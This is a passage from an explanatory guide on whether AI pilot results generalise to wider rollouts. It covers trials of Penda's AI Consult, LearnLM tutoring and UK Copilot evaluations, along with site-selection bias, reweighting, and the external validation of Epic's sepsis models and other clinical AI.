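Better decisions by officers may also make little difference to how patients fare. Trial co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up without much treatment.

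Some proxy measures can make bad care look good. Korom and colleagues checked how often patients sought care outside Penda after their visit. Of patients whose prescriptions the doctors considered inappropriate, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines, possibly because patients were happier when they went home with the drugs they wanted. An evaluator who treated staying with Penda as a sign of good care would have given credit for bad prescribing.

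The 2025 study also measured patients' health more directly. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. So even before the 2026 trial, the evidence that AI Consult improved notes was much stronger than the evidence that it improved patients' health.

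### The statement for AI Consult

Suppose a health ministry cites the 2026 trial to support its plan to install AI Consult in rural public clinics. The rollout column below is invented, but a ministry might have a plan like it.

| Item | Pilot: the 2026 trial | Planned rollout |
|---|---|---|
| System version | AI Consult 2.0 with GPT-4o, May 2025 release | The same software with a newer model |
| Users | Clinical officers in one private network with regular audits and peer review | Officers and nurses in public clinics with few audits |
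| People affected | Mostly urban patients with acute complaints | Rural patients, including those with long-term conditions |
| Workflow | Officers type notes during the visit | Many clinics write notes on paper and type them up later |
| Supervision | Officers decide; an independent board reviews safety | Officers decide; a district supervisor visits every three months |
| Comparison group | Officers at the same clinics without the tool | Current care at the rural clinics |
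| Outcome | Treatment failure within 14 days | Fewer deaths and hospital admissions |
| Duration | 12 weeks | Indefinite |

No row matches completely, and the most serious mismatch is probably workflow. Korom and colleagues found that some Penda clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicine when the warning appeared. Penda had to coach them to type during the visit. At a clinic that keeps paper notes, the warning would come too late at almost every visit. The ministry can either put computers in the consulting rooms or leave those clinics out.

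User support is another likely problem. During the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians had training but no coaching, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. The 13% reduction came after Penda appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Penda also fixed slow software during that first month, so coaching may not account for the whole difference. Still, a ministry that buys the software without the coaching has little reason to expect a 13% reduction.

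Other mismatches could work in the ministry's favour. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement, and that clinics with weaker systems might gain more. The comparison group may also have made the tool look less useful than it is. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in that group may have been using AI Consult the week before and could have kept good habits it taught them. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it.

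The Penda studies can't show whether these advantages would outweigh the problems. Having two studies doesn't help much here, because both took place in the same network and used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. In the rows on users, patients and workflow, the two studies count as evidence from one place.

*Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes a larger plan already under way, Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. According to GeekWire, the tools will help with patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. Most of these tasks differ from checking an officer's notes, so the Penda trial is weak evidence for them even if the clinics and patients turn out to be similar.

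### A tutor who checks every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi is an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a model that Google trained for teaching. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. The trial randomly assigned pupils to receive either written hints or a chat with a tutor. In the chat group, it also randomly assigned each session to have messages written by a human tutor or drafted by LearnLM. A human tutor read every draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

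Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after a written hint. The 5.5-point difference between supervised LearnLM and human tutors alone has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so LearnLM may have added nothing to what the tutors achieve by themselves. It is unlikely to have done much harm, though, and supervised LearnLM was clearly better than hints.

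A school that wants an AI tutor probably can't afford a qualified teacher to read every message, so its planned rollout differs seriously from the trial on supervision. Because no pupil in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, the trial provides no direct estimate of what would happen if one did.

The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no edits or with changes of only one or two characters. They found no harmful content and only five factual errors. These results are encouraging, but the errors came to light in a review of the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count omits any mistake that a tutor approved without noticing. Supervision also affected later drafts, because a tutor who corrected one message changed the conversation that LearnLM responded to in the next.

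Tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts. If those changes had fallen at random, 23% of sessions with five drafts would have had none. Changes probably clustered in difficult sessions, which would make the true share higher. The most common reason, in 44% of cases, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. Without a tutor to step in, some of those pupils might have stopped. Factual accuracy, which many schools would worry about first, was a much smaller problem.

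The school could drop the assumption by keeping the tutors and having each supervise several chats at once. In a survey, 82% of the tutors chose help with supporting several pupils at a time as LearnLM's most useful feature. But the trial's design made it impossible to measure rigorously how many chats a tutor could handle, and a tutor with ten chats open would check each message less carefully than the tutors in the trial did. The school could instead test the assumption by comparing fully supervised sessions with sessions in which a tutor watches and intervenes only if something goes wrong.

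The pilot differs from the rollout in other ways besides supervision. The trial lasted seven weeks and covered only maths, where Eedi could give LearnLM the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception, which isn't possible for a history essay. The trial measured lasting learning with a single multiple-choice question on the next topic, a proxy for the exam results most schools care about. Google has also since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, so a school would be buying a different version from the one tested.

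### Minutes saved with Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. From October to December 2024, the British government gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year. The figure comes from 7,115 survey responses, with no comparison group. Staff chose from time ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and analysts took the middle of each range.

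The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment with 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), drew on more detailed data. For a week, 300 people kept diaries of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time as lost.

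These corrections removed more than half of the apparent saving. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours a task to 0.6. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because people discarded many of the pictures or had never needed them. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Multiplying each average by the number of times the task appears in the diaries gives a total saving of between four and five hours per person per week before the corrections, and about two hours after them.

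Two hours a week is about 24 minutes a day, close to the cross-government figure. The match may well be a coincidence, because the cross-government survey made no such corrections, and the Department for Business and Trade warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments. The diaries also rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot. To check those guesses, evaluators watched 11 people do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with over 41 for those without it. But Copilot users took longer over data analysis in Excel and made more mistakes. Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain either result.

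A later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a proper comparison group. It compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those from 2,535 staff who had no licence, adjusting for job, grade and attitude to AI.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
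|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One estimate of daily saving per person | Diary of individual tasks, plus a few observed tasks | Survey of users and non-users |
| Comparison group | None | Only for the observed tasks | Staff without licences |
| Correction for unused output and unnecessary tasks | No | Yes | None reported |
| Result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved on drafting to 0.6 hours lost on scheduling, per task | 19 minutes a day |

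The 19-minute estimate is the best of the daily figures, but it still relies on staff self-reports. Managers and colleagues had nominated many users for licences, and others had volunteered, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the adjustments missed.

None of these evaluations shows that departments got more done. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. But its evaluators had not made productivity a key aim and collected little data on it, so their finding doesn't show that productivity stayed flat. In interviews, some staff said they had moved on to more valuable work, while others had used the time for training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but doesn't get a licence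 or pension processed sooner.

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to give Copilot to staff in its Jobcentres, the local offices where people claim benefits and get help finding work. Its trial covered only central office staff, who mainly used Copilot to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and search for information. Jobcentre staff spend much of their day talking to claimants. The trial and the rollout would therefore differ in the rows for users, people affected and workflow, and also in the outcome row if the aim were faster decisions on claims. The department could test whether Copilot speeds up decisions fairly cheaply, by giving licences to a random half of the staff at several Jobcentres and counting how many claims each group settled and how many of its decisions later needed correcting.

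## Checking how the pilot's sites and users were chosen

Organisations seldom choose pilot sites at random. A hospital group tends to start with the department whose head asked for the software, whose records are in good order and whose staff have time to learn it. The vendor wants a success to advertise, so it sends experienced people to help. These advantages can improve the pilot's results, and departments that join later will probably have fewer of them.

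Site-selection bias arises when the sites that try a system first differ from other sites in ways that affect how well it works. Random assignment within the pilot doesn't prevent this bias, and Bouyamourn (2025) points out in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* that it can't be detected from a trial's own results.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large trials in the 1990s that tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The organisers accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients there might have done better on drugs. American hospitals that host trials also tend to be larger and more urban than the rest, with more advanced technology and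 fewer deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia.

The bias can also make a pilot understate AI's benefits. An organisation that likes to test new ideas may already have adopted several good ones, which leaves less for the next one to improve. Agweyu and colleagues suspected something like this at Penda's clinics.

### Early and late sites at Opower

The clearest measurement of site-selection bias comes from outside AI, in a programme to save electricity. Opower mails households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggests ways to use less. Allcott had results from 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households served by 58 electricity companies. The letters were much the same everywhere, so differences in results between sites came mostly from the customers and the places.

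Allcott tested how well data from the first ten sites could have predicted the results at later ones. Those ten sites had 508,000 households in different parts of the country, and the letters cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. He used two methods to adjust this figure for differences between households at the early and later sites, such as home size and heating type. The methods predicted savings of 1.92% and 1.67% at the next 101 sites. The actual average was 1.26%, so the predictions were too high by about a half and a third. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

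The adjustment that produced the 1.92% figure made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved more than others and were three times as common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the estimate, but the later sites saved less. The predictions for individual sites also showed no correlation with the actual results there.

The way Opower found its early sites favored good results, though nobody had rigged them. Its founders started with people they knew, then called other companies that might be interested, and talked to 50 to 100 companies to sign up the first ten. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to agree, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Many for-profit companies waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers tended to respond less. Companies also often began with the households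 that used the most electricity and so had the most to save. Each new group of households a company added saved, on average, 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

The electricity company characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Adding more sites also helped only slowly. Averaging the sites in the order they joined was a less accurate guide to all 111 than averaging the same number of randomly chosen sites, until only the last 10 to 30 were missing.

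A buyer shouldn't treat a third or a half as a standard discount for AI pilots. Opower's letters need almost no work from local staff, whereas a hospital tool depends on people who may be much less keen at the next hospital, so the bias there could well be larger. But the letters saved electricity at all 111 sites, by between 0.5% and 2.63%. A company that needed to save only 0.4% would have been right to trust the early results, even though they were biased.

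### The 5 percent problem

A pilot can also mislead when its results describe only some of its users. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt looked at studies of online maths programs in American schools. Researchers at Khan Academy, a maths practice website, studied 99 school districts and reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations for pupils who used the site for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week, but only 4.7% of pupils did so. Studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL reported gains of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.14 standard deviations, again for pupils who used the programs as recommended. Horn (2024), in *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math*, puts the share of such pupils at roughly 5% in each study.

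A school pays for the software for all its pupils, so it needs to know the average effect on everyone who gets access. If 4.7% of pupils gain 0.26 standard deviations and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.012 standard deviations, which would move a pupil at the 50th percentile up by less than one percentile point. The true average could be higher, because pupils who practise for 15 minutes a week may learn something too.

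It could also be lower, because the 0.26 may not be an effect of the software. Hilary Yamtich, a teacher in Oakland who ran her own study, told Holt that more motivated pupils are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. Such pupils might have gained as much from practice on paper. In Washington, DC, the pupils who used another program, Zearn, the most were more likely to come from richer areas and less likely to be at risk of falling behind, though the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Comparing heavy users with everyone else mixes the effect of the software with whatever made those pupils heavy users. The fair comparison, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis, is between all the pupils who had access, whether or not they used the software, and similar pupils without access.

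American rules on buying programs for schools with many poor pupils don't prevent the problem. Holt says they require evidence of effectiveness from at least 300 pupils but don't specify what share of all pupils those 300 must represent. At Khan Academy's rate of use, a vendor would find 300 suitable pupils among about 6,400 with access.

Workplace pilots have a similar weakness when they rely on volunteers. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers received about 70% of the Copilot licences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that findings from people who already know AI tools well may not hold for those with less experience. A manager can check for this by comparing volunteers with randomly chosen colleagues, as long as the results for both groups include everyone who got a licence, even people who never opened the program.

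Evidence that could settle such questions is scarce in education. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) report that they could not find a single example of anyone demonstrating external validity in educational AI. Their position paper is about how people label teaching data and describes no systematic search, so a few examples may exist, but a school should not assume that a vendor has one.

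### Correcting for a different mix of people

If a pilot measured the effect separately for each group of people or cases, a decision-maker can allow for a different mix in the rollout. Statisticians call this reweighting:

Rollout effect = the sum, over all groups, of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

Take an invented drafting tool at a benefits office. It raises the share of claims that staff settle on time by 10 percentage points for simple claims and 2 points for complex ones. In the pilot, 80% of claims were simple, so the overall effect was:

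(10 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.2) = 8.4 points

At the rollout offices, only 30% are simple:

(10 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.7) = 4.4 points

The tool works as well as before on each kind of claim, but the overall benefit falls by almost half, from 8.4 to 4.4. The new figure is also less certain, because it depends mostly on the result for complex claims, which made up only a fifth of the pilot. If outcomes vary equally within both groups, the standard error of the new figure is 1.6 times that of the old one.

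The formula fails if the rollout includes a group absent from the pilot. Suppose the mix at the new offices is 30% simple claims, 50% complex claims and 20% claims from self-employed people, none of whom took part in the pilot. The groups the pilot covered contribute 4 points to the overall effect. If the effect on self-employed people could be anything from −10 to 10, the overall effect could be anything from 2 to 6. An office that needs an effect of at least 1 point can go ahead on that basis, but one that needs at least 5 should test the tool on self-employed people first.

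Reweighting also fails if the tool's benefit depends on an unmeasured difference between the groups. Suppose experienced caseworkers handled all the simple claims in the pilot and new staff handled all the complex ones, and the tool helped experienced staff more, whatever the type of claim. If experienced staff handle only 10% of claims at the rollout offices, the true effect there is (10 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.9), or 2.8 points, but reweighting by type of claim still gives 4.4. Nobody could detect this mistake from the pilot data, because experienced and new staff never handled the same type of claim.

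Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim address this problem in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014). They define "transportability" as a licence to apply an effect found by experiment in one population to another where researchers can only observe. In their example, researchers measure an effect at each age in a Los Angeles trial and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results to match New York's mix of ages.

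Now suppose that they recorded language skill instead of age. Skill varies with age but doesn't influence the effect, and the two cities differ in skill. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. If the cities differ in age, the result may need correcting. The data on skill would be the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

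They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two populations might differ. Any part of the process left unmarked is assumed to work the same way in both. If every place is marked, there is no basis for carrying anything over from the experiment. A manager can use the idea without the mathematics. For each group in the reweighting, the manager can write down why the effect on that group should be the same at the new offices, then ask someone who works there whether the reason is true.

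Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula goes wrong when the groups depend on something the treatment itself changes. For this reason, a school that plans to make half its pupils practise on Khan Academy for 30 minutes a week can't assume an average gain of half of 0.26, or 0.13. Most of those pupils would be practising because the school made them, whereas the study's heavy users were the few who reached 30 minutes under ordinary conditions. There is little reason to expect both groups to gain the same amount.

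Reweighting is still worth doing when the groups are sensible, since it usually gives a better estimate than ignoring a known difference in the mix. But the corrected figure may keep much of the original bias. Allcott's predictions used more elaborate versions of this correction, with good data on households, and were still too high.

### Why one site cannot show how much sites vary

Suppose a pilot at one hospital finds a gain of 4 points, with a standard error of 1. Every hospital might gain about 4, or gains might range from −5 to 13 with this hospital in the middle. The pilot data would look the same in both cases, however long the pilot ran.

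Results from several sites make it possible to separate between-site variation from chance. The measured results differ partly because the true effects differ and partly because of sampling error, and the two parts add up when squared:

(spread of true effects)² = (spread of measured results)² − (typical standard error)²

Across Opower's 111 sites, the estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 points and an average standard error of 0.18. The true effects therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.41 points, so most of the variation came from real differences between sites.

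A decision-maker can then work out a prediction range, which should contain the true effect at a new site about 95% of the time. Suppose that several pilots of a tool give an average gain of 4 points, the true effects have a spread of 3, and the average has a standard error of 1. The uncertainty about a new site combines the last two figures:

√(3² + 1²) = 3.2

4 ± (2 × 3.2) = roughly −2 to 10

The 95% confidence interval for the average is only 2 to 6. A vendor could truthfully present that interval as strong evidence that the tool works on average, even though a new site would have about a one in ten chance of being worse off with it. Testing the tool at hundreds more sites would hardly narrow the range of likely effects at a new site, because the spread of 3 between sites would remain. Narrowing that range much would require finding out why sites differ and which kind the new one is.

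The calculation is somewhat optimistic. A standard error of 1 could come from as few as nine sites (3 ÷ √9 = 1), which is too few to estimate the spread more than roughly. Allowing for that widens the range to about −3 to 11. The calculation also assumes that the new site is like a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. If the earlier sites were unusually keen, the whole range is too high.

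For Opower, the same method gives a range of about 0.5% to 2.1%, so a company that joined could be fairly confident of saving something. Few programmes are so predictable. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme in developing countries, such as cash payments, school meals and small loans. None of them involved AI. She estimated how well the results for one kind of programme and one outcome would predict the result of another, similar study. In the median case, the prediction had a 67% chance of getting the direction of the effect right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error was more than twice the size of the average effect. Collins, in *Generalisability*, gives 61% for direction, from the 2020 version of Vivalt's paper.

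Chance accounted for only 9% of the variation in Vivalt's data, so larger studies would not have solved the problem. Some programmes were much more predictable than others. The probability of correctly predicting the direction of the effect was at least 90% for bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For small loans and lessons in managing money, it was only slightly above 50% for most outcomes. Software might vary less than these programmes because every site can run the same version, but its users and the work they do still vary.

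Vivalt (2020) reports that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for study size. A ministry that takes over a pilot from a university team may therefore see smaller effects than the pilot did. She also found that accounting for studies' characteristics could appreciably reduce the unexplained variation in their results, so it is worth recording who ran each pilot and under what conditions.

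How much an effect differs among a single pilot's users is little help in judging how much it would differ between sites. In an analysis on her website, Vivalt found a fairly strong correlation of 0.54 between the two kinds of variation when she averaged over all the studies of a programme and outcome, but the link was much noisier for individual studies.

### Choosing sites for a better pilot

An organisation that runs its own pilot can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the sites itself instead of waiting for volunteers. Allcott recommends drawing them at random from the target population if the budget allows, or at least making an effort to recruit reluctant sites. Random choice protects against differences nobody has thought of, and in his data it gave better predictions than self-selection even with fairly few sites.

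When a pilot has very few sites, choosing them deliberately may work even better. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data from South Asia to compare ways of choosing where to experiment. Policies lost a lot of efficiency when they relied on randomly chosen sites, or on the sites with the largest expected effects, instead of the best sites for informing decisions elsewhere. A vendor would pick the sites with the largest expected effects.

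Bouyamourn's method chooses pilot sites to guard against a particular worry, such as a rollout that reaches poorer schools than the pilot did. In a simulation based on a Tennessee class-size experiment, the rollout schools were one standard deviation more disadvantaged than the rest. Estimates from randomly chosen schools were off by 4.2 test-score points on average, compared with 1.2 for schools chosen by the method. But the simulation supplied the correct direction of the difference, which a real planner would have to guess.

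A benefits agency with money for four pilot offices could reasonably divide all its offices into well-staffed and short-staffed groups and draw two at random from each. Four offices are too few to measure well how much results vary between offices, but a large gap between the two groups would still show up before the rollout.

### What to ask the vendor

Most buyers have to judge a pilot that someone else ran, and the vendor usually knows more about the sites than the published account reports. A buyer should ask how the vendor chose the sites, and in particular whether they volunteered, had worked with the vendor before, or had to pass a test of data quality or staffing. If there was a test, the buyer should find out how many of its own sites would pass. It should also ask how many hours the vendor's staff spent at each site, and whether the price of the rollout includes the same help.

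The next question is which sites refused to join the pilot, and why. Opower's founders approached at least five companies for each one that joined at the start. Allcott also describes an evaluation of a federal job-training programme whose organisers approached 200 sites, of which 16 agreed. Whether refusals matter depends on the reasons. If a hospital refused because it was moving to a new building, that matters little to a buyer. But if five refused because their records were on paper, the pilot's results may not apply to a buyer that also keeps paper records. A vendor that kept no list of refusals cannot show that its sites were typical.

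The buyer should ask which sites and users dropped out, and whether the reported average includes them. Suppose ten schools start a pilot, four give up, and the six that finish report an average gain of 5 points. If the other four gained nothing, the average across all ten is 3 points. The buyer should ask for the result among everyone who received access, and for permission to call at least one site that left. If the vendor can't supply figures for the missing sites, the buyer can count their gain as zero and see whether the rollout would still be worth its cost.

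## Testing the model on the new site's own data

A buyer can check a vendor's accuracy claims by testing the model on the new site's own data. Accuracy is usually the easiest of a rollout's assumptions to test, and the test is worth doing because about half of radiology algorithms perform noticeably worse at a new hospital.

### Why accuracy changes between sites

The new site may have a different mix of cases. Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds hospitals' patient records, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version of the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco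 and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for each hospital, including an AUROC of 0.72 at one where 4% of patients had sepsis and 0.54 at another where 12% did.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common a condition is, so the sepsis rate alone can't explain that gap. A more likely reason is that very sick patients have similar records whether or not they have sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern within a single group of hospitals in Massachusetts, where a newer version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

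Hospitals also differ in when and how they record data. The newer version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a routine test that some hospitals run faster than others. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis in that first hour with no blood count available, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Blank entries can also mean different things at different hospitals. Dutta and colleagues' model treats a blank entry for oxygen as a patient breathing ordinary air. That works if nurses leave the entry blank for patients who need no extra oxygen, but it would cause errors at a hospital where they leave it blank because they are busy.

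### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also pick up a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

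A neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUROC fell to 0.815. The 0.931 was misleading even for the original hospitals, because the network scored 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone.

The pooled figure was higher because AUROC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and most of these pairs came from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. So in roughly 73% of pairs (0.91 × 0.80), the case came from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH. A model could rank all of those pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score, without using any signs of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues calculated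 that this rule alone would give an AUROC of 0.861.

The X-rays contain enough information for a network to use such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The letters that mark a patient's left or right side were among the influential clues.

They then built artificial training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A network trained on a set where the rate was about ten times higher at one hospital than at the other did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but worse on X-rays from Indiana, than a network trained on equal rates. This is strong evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a clue.

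Newer networks are probably better at finding pneumonia, but for any model, a single accuracy figure pooled across test sites may mostly reflect differences between the sites. A buyer should therefore ask for the accuracy at each site separately.

### When the right answer is local

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments based on the preferences of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reported that Watson matched the recommendations of doctors at a hospital in Bangalore, India, in 96% of lung cancer cases. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) found that Watson's preferred treatment matched the one received by 48.9% of 656 colon cancer patients at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea.

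The Indian and Korean figures are for different cancers, so they don't show that agreement halved between the two countries. IBM reported 81% agreement for colon cancer in Bangalore. The figures also depend on what counts as agreement. Lee and colleagues' figure rises to 65.8% if it includes every case in which they found Watson's advice acceptable. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, from the same Korean hospital, gives 88.4% when treatments that Watson listed only "for consideration" also count as matches. IBM didn't explain in its post which treatments it counted.

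Some of the disagreement came from local conditions, though. Watson's preferred treatment matched the doctors' choice for 63.8% of patients under 70 but only 20.2% of older ones, and Lee and colleagues named age and insurance reimbursement among the main reasons for the low match. IBM attributed a 49% match for certain stomach cancers in Incheon to differences in treatment guidelines and available drugs. A recommendation that would be sound in New York is little help to a patient whose insurance won't pay for the drug.

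Agreement also doesn't show who was right. The New York approach might have been better for some of the older Korean patients. So before a hospital tests a system like this, it has to decide whose judgement will count as correct. A panel of its own specialists who haven't seen the system's advice would be a reasonable choice.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

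The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap largely to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted on it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal health agencies use, and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

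A later Michigan study of about 77,000 patients showed that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics, in which case its alarms could be accurate but too late to help.

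Michigan's results were not a fluke. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 independent studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for the five models that had more than one study:

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent studies | Lowest and highest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
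| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

On average, the deterioration model performed almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, so a vendor's figure isn't always inflated. But its performance ranged from mediocre to good depending on the patients. Some of the lowest results came from unusual groups, such as 500 patients with COVID or 467 receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model can be tuned to each site. That is a fair point about sepsis, since every sepsis result in the table is for version 1.

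### Version 2 and its thresholds

Epic released version 2 in 2022, with a new algorithm that a hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own data. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

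| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four systems, but the choice of hospital mattered about as much as the choice of version. At one system, version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84, higher than version 2's at Michigan. The 60% excludes patients who met the definition in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alarm that caught 60% of the rest would catch only about 42% of all cases there.

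A hospital can't simply copy another site's alarm threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed every patient whose score peaked between 14 and 36, and so caught fewer than 60% of cases. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but with more false alarms. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't probabilities, and each health system had trained its own version of the model, so the same score could mean different things at Emory and Michigan.

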